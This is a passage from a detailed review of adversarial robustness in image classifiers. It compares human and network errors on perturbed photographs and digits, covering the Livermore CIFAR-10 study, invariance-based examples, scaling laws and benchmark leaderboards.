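The calculation does not guarantee that patterns strong enough to survive training are visible or meaningful to people. Salvatore and colleagues found that even highly robust networks accept far too many images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested robust networks on images built to make them disagree with one another, and found that individual networks mostly matched people's answers at chance level.

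Even so, other researchers find robust networks better guides to vision. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared a large set of networks with recordings from primate visual cortex. Of the measures it tested, only adversarial robustness predicted how well a network matched the recordings for naturalistic images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) applies the idea to image generation by adversarially training a classifier so that its gradients will add visible features of the desired class.

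*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* reports the same contrast in models of brain areas. Nikolas McNeal and Apurva Ratan Murty found that perturbations designed on one standard model had little effect on the others, even though all the models predicted the brain scans about equally well. Perturbations designed on robust models transferred better. When the researchers let these grow until the predicted brain response changed by a fixed amount, the perturbations for an area that responds to faces made pictures look more or less face-like, and those for an area that responds to scenes turned people into parts of the background. The changes in brain response are predictions from models, and McNeal and Ratan Murty did not test them on brains.

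For Gaziv's photographs, distance from the original does not by itself determine whether a change affects only the network or people too. Thirty units from a photograph of a dog, the standard network mislabels some images that people still see as a dog, while both people and the robust network call other images a cat. Relative to the network used to design them, the first group is in the machine-only region and the second is in the shared region.

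### Whether the person was wrong or the picture had changed

Gaziv and colleagues use the term "wormholes" for nearby images that people put in another category, and describe people's susceptibility to them as "bugs" in human vision. But if the perturbation has turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, people who answer "cat" are right, just as they would be right to read a 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5 as "5".

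An L2 budget of 30 is easily enough to change what a photograph shows. Squared distances add up over pixels, so replacing a fraction q of one photograph with the matching part of an unrelated one changes it by an L2 distance of about 130 × √q. A distance of 30 therefore allows q ≈ 5.3%, a square of about 52 by 52 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at a distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. A person who sees a pineapple in the edited photograph has not been fooled, because the photograph now shows one.

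The same laboratory had already made this objection. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier experiments on people for using large budgets. They wrote that changing people's answers is trivial with a budget above 20, because one can paste in the target object. Michael Lee and James DiCarlo worked on both that paper and the 2023 study, which described budgets up to 30 as "low-norm".

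The table puts several changes on the same scale. For Google's experiments, the L2 length is the largest that the per-pixel limit allows in a 224-by-224 picture.

| Change | L2 length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation aimed at a monkey's neurons, from Guo and colleagues | 1 | 51% correct at detecting it, where chance is 50% |
| Common training budget for robust ImageNet networks | 3 | Target chosen less than 10% of the time, even with the most efficient design network |
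| Object replaced by Tramèr and colleagues | 19 or 22 | A different object is in the picture |
| Google's 16-level perturbation, from standard networks | up to 24 | Few errors in naming |
| Targeted perturbation from the network trained at 3 | 30 | Target chosen about 60% of the time |
| Google's 32-level perturbation, from standard networks | up to 49 | 86.5% correct at telling cats from dogs without a time limit |

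The L2 budget of 30 is ten times the one commonly used for robust ImageNet networks. Spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by about two and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The 2023 results therefore don't show that people are easily misled at benchmark budgets.

People's response to random noise is a weak guide to how much a designed perturbation has changed a picture. The effects of noise on any particular feature mostly cancel out, while a designed perturbation can put the same total change into an eye, a snout or a patch of fur. People's tolerance for noise shows that most perturbations of this size are harmless, but not that all of them preserve the picture's content.

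Later work from the laboratory gives more direct evidence that these perturbations contain real features. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to perturb images so as to strengthen the correct class instead of causing errors. When people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animals for 17 milliseconds, their accuracy rose from 75% to 84% at a perturbation budget of 20. Ordinary tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, even though they changed the pictures more.

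They then tried to teach people to identify four unfamiliar species of moth. One group trained on photographs enhanced with a budget of 8, which shrank to zero during training. On new, unaltered photographs, this group scored 58%, compared with 47% for people who trained without enhancement and 25% for guessing. One species has distinctive spots on its wings, which the enhancement had enlarged. Since the training carried over to unaltered photographs, the perturbations must have drawn attention to features that real moths have.

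If perturbations designed on a robust network add genuine features when they strengthen the correct class, they probably also add some when they target a wrong one. A real change in the picture is therefore the better explanation of most of the 60% result. The stable effect across viewing times also fits this explanation, since looking longer should correct a hasty mistake but would only make a cat that had been added to the picture clearer.

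The altered picture still deceives people in one sense. The camera photographed a dog, so someone who infers from the picture that a cat was there is wrong about the scene. A good forgery likewise misleads people about what happened, even though they correctly see what it depicts. This matters for security, but it is a different failure from that of a standard network, which labels an image a gibbon when people can see no trace of one.

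The experiment also leaves some doubt about how many pictures really acquired a new human label. People had to choose one of nine buttons, so they couldn't answer "part dog, part cat" or "I can't tell". Some pictures may well have been mixtures, because Gaziv and colleagues found that when they aimed at two animals at once, people often divided their answers between the two. Viewing time was also limited for everyone in the study. Asking new viewers to describe the pictures in their own words, with no time limit, would show how many had changed completely and how many had become ambiguous.

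People may also disagree about such pictures. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from another laboratory, generated about 20,000 images of digits near the decision boundaries of networks, for instance between 3 and 7. They used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep the images looking like handwriting. The answers of 246 participants were clearly divided for more than half of the images. Networks trained on these answers predicted fairly well which images would divide people. For one network, the rank correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Training on one person's answers improved the prediction for that person by about another five percentage points.

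These images were new, so they had no original label to change. But the result complicates the idea that all people share a single decision boundary. Near that boundary, one person can see a 3 where another sees a 7, and neither is necessarily mistaken. Gaziv's group had not determined which of their wormholes work on everyone.

### Sensitive neurons behind stable perception

Part of the motivation for the 2023 experiments came from recordings in a monkey's brain. Guo's team recorded from a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They wanted to know how far a small perturbation could change the response of a single recording site, which picks up a few neighbouring neurons. For a site with response r, they defined its sensitivity as

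s(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean photographs. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a neuron, which fires in spikes per second, with a unit in a network, whose output has no natural scale.

To search for the maximum, the team used a robust ResNet-50 as a stand-in for the monkey's brain and improved it over six days. Each day they:

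1. designed perturbations on the current model for each of 21 recording sites;
2. showed the monkey clean and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each;
3. retrained the model on the recorded responses.

Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of perturbations with a budget of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. The final figures are still lower bounds because the model remained imperfect.

IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, as one would expect from the stability of human vision. But units in robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Because better attacks could only raise the sensitivity measured in the monkey, Guo and colleagues concluded that robust networks were already, unit by unit, at least as robust as these neurons.

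Small perturbations could even override a site's apparent preference for one category over another. The researchers identified the ImageNet categories that excited each site most and least. On average, a perturbation of about 4 was enough to make a picture from the least preferred category excite the site as much as one from the most preferred. At 10, such pictures produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean pictures from the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually did not look to the researchers like members of the most preferred category.

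This seems hard to reconcile with stable perception, and Guo's group offered two explanations. Recognition might be less robust than people assume, or the brain might correct for the errors of individual neurons by combining the responses of many. The 2023 experiments support the first explanation to some extent, but changing people's answers took larger budgets than changing the neurons' responses. Even perturbations designed on the most efficient network required a budget of 9 to make people choose the target 10% of the time.

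That difference could arise because a category judgement combines many neurons. An attack on one site has to change only that site's response, while an attack on the judgement has to shift enough neurons in the same direction to outweigh the rest. Likewise, changing one unit in a network doesn't necessarily change the label. So the recordings show that primate neurons have adversarial weaknesses, but not that monkeys or people misidentify objects when perturbations are this small.

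The laboratory has since shown that it can steer these neurons precisely. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted a robust network to about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques, then designed perturbations to raise activity at chosen sites without changing activity at the others. In one experiment, activity at three targeted sites rose by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations of the site's normal responses, while the remaining sites changed little.

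The network consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. Much of this shortfall could come from the fitting, so it does not necessarily mean that the network is a poor model of vision. When the researchers replaced the monkey with units from the network itself and fitted the model to them in the same way, precision still fell to about a fifth of the prediction.

The perturbations were nearly imperceptible to the naked eye. The researchers did not test what the monkeys saw, but they suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept, so that a neuron can fire far outside its usual range while the picture looks the same.

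## How many of a robust classifier's errors people share

Gaziv and colleagues used large perturbations, so their results don't show whether people share a robust network's errors at the budgets researchers use to rank networks. Bartoldson and colleagues, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network that set a record for robustness, attacked it in the standard way, and then tried to name the pictures it got wrong. Their counts nearly fill the four-cell table.

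CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An animal's ear may be only two or three pixels wide, so even the usual budget of 8/255 can blur it or suggest a beak.

### The attack and the raters

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth alters square patches at random and measures how the network's output changes. Researchers adopted AutoAttack because it needs no tuning by hand, and a badly tuned attack makes a weak network look strong. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking.

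The Livermore network has 366 million weights. The team trained it adversarially on 500 million images, most of them made by image generators. The network labelled 93.68% of the clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 failures.

Three people then labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images, working at their own pace over several days. For each image they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the altered images.

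Bartoldson's group called an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. One correct answer without high confidence wasn't enough, because people who can't make out a picture sometimes guess right. If four raters guess at random among ten classes, at least one is right 34% of the time, but two or more are right only 5% of the time. Under the group's rule, 1,902 of the network's failures were valid and 727 were invalid.

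| | People still give the original label | People no longer give it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network still gives the original label** | 7,371, assumed | not tested |
| **Network no longer gives it** | 1,902 | 727 |

On this count, people share about 28% of the network's errors, and the other 72% fool only the machine.

### Two kinds of invalid image

The team calls an invalid image deceptive if the network and most of the people gave it the same wrong label. About 284 of the invalid images, or 39%, are deceptive. In one, a horse has become what looks like a dog, and in others a cat has turned into a bird and a bird into a deer. The clean versions show no trace of the new animal.

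The remaining invalid images, about 443, are ambiguous and show nothing clearly. Raters described some as warped or as having part of the object blurred into the background. People and the network both fail on these images, but they don't make the same mistake. If sharing an error means giving the same wrong answer, people share only about 11% of the network's 2,629 errors.

Given Gaziv's results, we should expect attacks on a robust network to produce images that deceive people. The Livermore team draws the security lesson that a more robust network is also a better tool for making such images, even with a simple attack.

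The same thing can happen during training. The team showed an image of a horse altered by the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training, and it looked like something between a horse and a dog. Since the training label stays "horse", such examples may train the network to classify images differently from people.

### How the human estimate works

The paper puts average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. The three people correctly named an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 altered images, or 63.7%. The team assumed that they would also have named all 7,371 of the others correctly:

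(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

GPT-4 named 1,160 of the altered images correctly, which gives it 85.31% by the same method.

Nobody showed people the 7,371 images on which AutoAttack failed to change the network's answer. Some of those perturbations could still mislead a person, which would put the images in the human-only region. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately built such images by changing a digit's identity within a perturbation budget. People also sometimes mislabel ordinary photographs this small. If they had misnamed 3% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to about 88%. The team therefore describes its figure as an upper bound.

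It is an upper bound only for these particular images, because the attack was designed to find the network's weaknesses, not people's. The team makes this point in a footnote and also warns against concluding that GPT-4 is more robust than the team's network, since the attack did not target GPT-4 either. So 90.46% is how often people can still read images made to fool one network, and human robustness at 8/255 remains unmeasured.

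### Errors that came before the attack

The average rater also misnamed roughly 300 to 400 of these 2,629 pictures in their clean form. The paper reports only that the raters' average score was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the clean ones, so this range is an estimate. They scored about 89% on the clean pictures if the drop was 25 percentage points, or about 85% if it was a quarter of the clean score.

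An average rater made 954 errors on the altered versions. Between 31% and 42% of these therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of the pictures, and the attack added only about 560 to 660. The added errors amount to around 6% of the whole test set, compared with the 9.5% implied by the human estimate. The true effect might be even smaller, because the raters labelled the clean versions after the altered ones, so practice or memory may have raised their clean scores.

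The network's error count needs the same correction. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 test images before the attack, all of which are among the 2,629. The attack caused the other 1,997 errors. For every ten correct answers the network lost to the attack, an average rater lost about three.

The four-cell table was meant for images that people and the machine both labelled correctly at the start, so those 632 don't belong in it. The paper doesn't report how they divide between valid and invalid. If all of them were invalid, only 95 of the 727 shared errors would be due to the attack. If all were valid, the machine-only count would fall from 1,902 to 1,270.

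The validity rule also makes it easy for an image to count as valid. Suppose an altered picture looks equally like a dog and a horse, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random. At least two will pick the original label 69% of the time, so the image will usually count as valid even though people can't tell what it is. An image also counts as valid when some raters confidently call it a horse and others confidently call it a dog, as long as at least two choose the original label.

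The published averages limit how much this matters, because they imply that the three people gave about 985 wrong answers on the 1,902 valid images. Each image that most of them got wrong accounts for at least two of those answers, so there can be at most 492 such images. On at least 1,410 images, then, at least two of the three people chose the original label. Even if the network had already misclassified 632 of those before the attack, 778 would remain.

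So the attack turned between 8% and 19% of the test set into images that fool only the machine, even though this was the most robust network of its time.

### Who the raters were

All three raters belonged to the research group. They knew CIFAR-10 and that the pictures had been attacked, and the labelling page showed them their scores and how often they had agreed with the network. Familiarity with the ten classes probably helped, but people who suspect that an attack has destroyed some of the pictures may give up on a hard one sooner than a stranger would. Three people are also too few to show how much the split would change with different raters.

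GPT-4's vote could also make an image count as valid when one person had named it correctly with low confidence. In a small trial, warning GPT-4 that some pictures might have been attacked raised its score by about 5%, so a different prompt would have moved a few images from one group to the other. The team kept the shorter prompt because its human raters had not received instructions that detailed.

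To make up for the small panel, the team put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where visitors label the altered version of each picture and then the clean one. The quiz could show whether the same images fool people outside the panel. It can't replace the original count, which requires all 2,629 images or a random sample of them.

### Whether larger networks would close the gap

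Bartoldson's group also wanted to know whether robustness would keep improving with more training. They ran more than 200 training runs on networks of 6 million to 316 million weights, using between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. To these results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large.

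The quality of the synthetic images also matters. The team measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and equals 0 for a perfect match. In one version of the law, both B and E depend on the FID. When the FID is 0, this version gives A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

A second formula converts loss into accuracy under attack:

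accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With L = 0.48, the accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. This assumes an endless supply of synthetic images as good as real ones. For one of the team's best generators, with an FID of 1.76, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the plateau is only about 84%.

The law is accurate near the data it was fitted to. The record network was larger than any network used in the fit and was trained on five times as many images as any of them. The law predicts a score of about 73.5% for it, and the measured score was 73.71%. The law also correctly implied that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights beat it by almost a percentage point with the same training compute.

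The team estimates that reaching human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took roughly 1.4 × 10²¹, about 700 million times fewer. For 10³⁰ operations, the formula gives a network of about 3 trillion weights, 45 trillion training images and an accuracy of about 89%.

No one should take such an extrapolation literally, because it extends a curve by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the curve describes one family of networks, WideResNets, trained with one method. The team concludes that better training algorithms and architectures are needed. There is already some evidence that architecture matters. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer that scored 74.97% under AutoAttack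 and 95.76% on clean images. They used 50 million synthetic images, a sixth of the number used for the Livermore record, but trained for much longer than usual.

Scaling may also work differently for other attacks. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that using ten times more data reduced the success rate of its attacks by about 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the Livermore team found that networks and training sets should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good.

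### Two estimates near 90%

The Livermore paper treats the agreement between the 89.8% plateau and the 90.46% human estimate as evidence for both figures. On this view, the scaling law levels off near 90% because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, and a classifier could get those right only by luck.

The mechanism is sound. A classifier that always matched the human label would still lose points whenever an attack made a horse look like a dog to people, because the benchmark's correct answer would still be "horse". A perfect score is therefore the wrong target at 8/255. But the closeness of the two numbers proves little, because the team also fitted the law with a different formula for data quality and got a lower plateau. That version has a remaining loss of 0.52 with perfect data, which the same conversion turns into a plateau of 86.8%, three points lower.

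The human estimate could easily have come out differently too. It includes errors that people made on clean pictures and leaves out any they would have made on the 7,371. It also depends on which network was attacked. Perturbations from a standard network rarely change what people see, so repeating the study with one, using the same people, pictures and budget, would probably give a human score well above 90%. The scaling law's plateau describes networks attacked through their own gradients, whereas the people saw images made to fool a network. The agreement between the two figures to within a point is therefore partly luck.

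### Scores without the invalid images

The team proposes removing the 727 invalid images from the test. This raises the network's score to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap between them grows slightly, from 16.75 to 16.97 percentage points.

A cleaned test set also favours the network that defined it. The Livermore network got all 727 images wrong, so dropping them can only help it. Another network may have labelled some of them correctly and would lose credit for that. Attacks on that network would also produce different altered images, perhaps spoiling photographs that survived the first attack. A fair version of the proposal would need people to check each new network's failures, which is the work the fixed budget was meant to avoid.

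### Where the leaderboards stand

In late 2026, the Livermore network is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The 75.28% at the top of Bunzel's survey belongs to a modified version of the network. The modification, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, which also makes the network harder to attack by following gradients. A stronger attack, adapted to MeanSparse, cut the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, so the modified version ranks below the original.

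| Test | Network | Clean images | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

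Wu and colleagues' network would rank first by its AutoAttack score, but it is not on the list. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large, Swin-L, a large transformer, leads Bunzel's survey, again with MeanSparse added. Its score of 62.12% may be too high, since adapted attacks lowered the scores of other MeanSparse networks by two to three points. One of those networks is on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with a hundred classes.

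Progress on these lists has slowed. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 list, and the record rose by almost 30 points between that work and 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024 and that the benchmark's image datasets had not changed for years.

RobustBench has not adopted the Livermore proposal. It scores networks on the full test set against the original labels and has no separate column for valid images. No other major robustness benchmark appears to remove invalid images either, though some individual studies check for them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), a software-testing paper, discards altered images whose human label no longer matches the original. Some of its test images come from CIFAR-10. Online workers labeled these, with at most 200 milliseconds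 to decide whether each picture showed a car.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people looked at photographs covered with geometric patterns and correctly named more than 93% of them at every level of difficulty, which confirmed that the pictures were still valid on the whole. Fazlija (2025) published a protocol and a database of altered ImageNet pictures for testing attacks on people, but the protocol measures whether people notice the change. A person may notice a change and still see the same object, or may see a dog without noticing that the picture was altered from one of a horse.

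## Handwritten digits that change for people but not for the network

The Livermore study did not test one case in its table, images that the network still labels as before but people no longer do. Tramèr and colleagues had searched for such images four years earlier, using handwritten digits from MNIST. They altered digits until people read them as different ones, while keeping the changes small enough for the best robust networks to withstand. Those networks mostly still gave the original label.

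Again, h is the machine's answer and c is the human label. The machine and people both label the clean image x correctly, and x′ is an altered copy with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

- x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if h(x′) = h(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x), and people can still name what x′ shows.

The first definition assumes that changes within the budget never alter the label people give an image. If that is true, the budget contains no invariance-based examples. Otherwise, an image within the budget can fall in any of the four cells. The human-only region includes both invariance-based examples and images that people can no longer name.

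How an image should be categorized also depends on the digit it started as. Suppose people read an image as a 5 and a network labels it 3. If it began as a 5, it fools only the machine, but if it began as a 3, it has changed only for people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, when they introduced invariance-based examples. They built an ImageNet network that can run backwards, then combined its outputs for one photograph with the rest of its internal values for another. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

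Jacobsen's group set no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker can easily keep the network's label unchanged, since any ordinary 8 that the network misreads as a 3 would count as an altered 3. Tramèr's group therefore added one.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

The researchers looked for the smallest change that would alter which digit people see, without using any network. In one example, they started with an 8. A program rotated the training digits of every other class by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, and slanted or resized them. None of this should change which digit a picture shows. The program then picked the version that differed from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which was a 3.

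The program copies only parts of the 3 onto the 8, to avoid changing more than necessary. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and tries each combination of clusters. Three clusters give eight combinations. One leaves the digit unconvincing as a 3, another makes a 3 but adds needless pixels at the bottom, and the best makes a 3 by changing a single cluster. To choose without human help, the program uses an image generator trained on digits to score how plausible each candidate is as its new class.

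This trimming halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. Papernot and colleagues' attack changed more pixels, 32, but left most digits readable.

For the L-infinity norm, the program moves every pixel towards the aligned digit as far as the budget allows. MNIST pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a budget of 0.4 lets a black background pixel rise to 0.4 and a white stroke fade to 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the budget.

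### What people and networks answered

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study. The table shows how often people changed their label when a digit was altered. For the automatically altered digits where they did, it also shows how often two networks agreed with them. One network had no defence, and the other had adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

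| Change to the digit | People switched label | Undefended network agreed | Robust network agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Budget 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Budget 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| Budget 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| Budget 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The paper counts a switch when at least 70% of the people who saw an image gave it the same new label, but the 21% may rest on a looser rule. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also gives 21% in a table, but its text reports agreement on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images. The result at 0.4 is firmer. A person using an editor changed the label of 44 digits out of 50, so the program's 37% reflects a weak search more than a shortage of such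 images.

Another group had certified a network by proving that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within a budget of 0.4 could make it give the wrong label. Tramèr's group ran it on all 100 automated images at that budget, including those to which people still gave the original label. The network gave the original label on 96% of the images but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

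These figures are almost exactly what a network would get by repeating the original label every time. People changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the original label still matched theirs on 63% and 12%. The paper calls 12% no better than chance, but the network wasn't guessing; it kept giving the original label, as its certificate guaranteed. The proof is still valid, because it guarantees only that the answer stays the same. A network that answered "3" to every image would also meet that guarantee, however many of its answers were wrong.

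The comparison in the table is weak evidence about whether robust training caused these errors or any network would have made them. It rests on only 55, 21 and 37 images, and the 2019 version reported an undefended network that did much worse. That network agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images, slightly less than some robust networks did, and on none of the images at 0.3.

A better test keeps the architecture fixed. Tramèr's group trained one design at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and its agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the budget rose. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off in a different network. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised that network's accuracy on ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9%, while its agreement with people on hand-made digits dropped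 from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### Features that are too robust

In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that shows how a network can be this stable and still score well on ordinary digits. It first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with a threshold of 0.5. If the original digit is pure black and white, changing its pixels by less than 0.5 makes no difference to the classifier. But people can see a grey stroke at 0.45, so someone can add grey strokes to a 1 until it looks like a 4, and the thresholding will turn it back into the original 1. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so thresholding barely affects accuracy on the usual test, and the test doesn't reveal the weakness.

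Tramèr's group calls a pattern an overly robust feature if it predicts the label in a tidy dataset and persists through changes large enough to alter the correct label. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would work poorly on digits drawn with pens of different widths.

The researchers also give a simple mathematical example. Suppose people label an image by the sign of one number, x₁, which is either +½ or −½. A second number, x₂, is either +1 or −1. Its sign nearly always matches that of x₁ in the collected data, but barely more often than chance elsewhere. A classifier that uses only x₂ scores well on the collected data, and no change of up to 0.99 alters its prediction. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 can flip its sign, and therefore the human label, without changing the classifier's prediction.

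The same blind spot can produce both kinds of error. In another example from the 2019 paper, points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, and the task is to tell the inner sphere from the outer. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions. An attacker can cause a sensitivity error by moving a point along the outer sphere until the classifier labels it as inner. The attacker can also cause an invariance error by pushing an inner point out to the larger sphere through the ignored dimensions, which doesn't change the classifier's output.

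### Why one budget cannot rule out both errors

For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its class for people:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a proper class other than c(x) }

Tramèr's group calls a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. Otherwise, the distance is misaligned.

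Exceptions are easy to find. A white vertical bar on a black background, ten pixels high and one pixel wide, looks like a 1. Adding four white pixels to the left of its top turns it into a 7. Shifting the bar sideways by one pixel changes 20 pixels, since ten turn black and ten turn white, but it is still a 1.

| Distance from the original "1" | The 7 | The shifted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 4 | 20 |
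| L2 norm | 2 | about 4.5 |
| L-infinity norm | 1 | 1 |

If a network is perfectly robust to changes within a budget of fewer than 4 pixels, it can still misread the shifted 1. With a budget of 4 to 19 pixels, it must call the 7 a "1" and may still misread the shifted 1. With a budget of 20 or more, it reads the shifted 1 correctly but must still call the 7 a "1". Measuring the changes with the L-infinity norm doesn't solve the problem, because both changes are the same size under that norm.

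A network that always matched people would make neither of these errors, though a benchmark would mark it wrong on the 7 at any budget of 4 or more. The conflict therefore comes from the training goal and the scoring rule, which require a wrong answer only when ε is larger than ε* for some of the images. But robust training can push networks towards the human-only region at smaller budgets too. Tramèr's group found that even networks robust only to very small changes, below 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, did worse on the altered digits than undefended ones. The insensitivity a network learns evidently extends beyond its training budget.

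An aligned distance could remove the conflict, but Tramèr's group prove that building one is as hard as building a classifier that matches people everywhere. With an aligned distance, a classifier can store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the closest example. The example from the right class is always the closest, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier labels them the same and 1 if it doesn't.

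Alignment in this sense is very strict. A photograph of a black cat would have to be closer to every photograph of a white cat than to any photograph of a black dog. The lemma therefore rules out a shortcut to a perfect distance, but it does not rule out better ones. The second half of the proof also shows that if testers derive the distance from the network they are testing, the network will look perfectly robust whatever mistakes it makes, because two images count as close only when the network gives them the same label.

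### From digits to photographs

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 allow changes of about 77 and 102 brightness levels, compared with 8 for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 4 for those in ImageNet. At 0.4, the contrast between a white stroke and its black background can shrink to a fifth of its original value. The common L2 budget for ImageNet is 3, which is enough to turn three pixels from black to white but far below the 19 needed to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple.

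Tramèr's group chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes, and predicted that the trade-off would appear in other tasks as robustness improved. They pointed to defences designed to withstand changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although earlier work had shown that changes of that size can turn one class into another. There is less evidence at the usual 8/255. The invalid CIFAR-10 images show that some labels do change within that limit, but the network also misclassified all of those images. Nobody seems to have searched at 8/255 for photographs that can be altered so that people see a different class but a robust network's prediction stays the same. Such images probably exist, but at 8/255 they should be much rarer than on MNIST.

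Photographs are easy to alter so that people misidentify them but a network does not, if the changes can far exceed the usual limits on perturbation size. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the ordinary attack by lowering the network's loss for the original label while keeping the image at least a set distance from the photograph. A standard CIFAR-10 network labeled every image correctly with nearly full confidence, even when the perturbation had an L2 length of about 16, nine times the usual limit. Five people named 85% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 8% or 9% of the images at the two largest distances.

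The human sample is tiny, and the 8% is one correct answer out of twelve. People mostly chose "cannot tell", so these images are not invariance-based examples in Tramèr's sense. People also scored only 5% to 8% on images with random noise of the same length, so the surprising result is that the network kept its label, not that people failed. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to hold at its original label, so the human-only region is not just a side effect of training for robustness, even if such training enlarges the part within the budget.

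Overall, the changes that robust networks ignore may be closer to those people ignore than is the case for standard networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified images that had been altered heavily without changing a network's response. People's performance across these images correlated strongly with that of every robust network tested, but with that of only some standard networks. However, some changes that a robust network ignored still confused people and other networks. These findings are compatible with the digit results, which concern only changes chosen to turn one digit into another.

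### Distances modelled on perception

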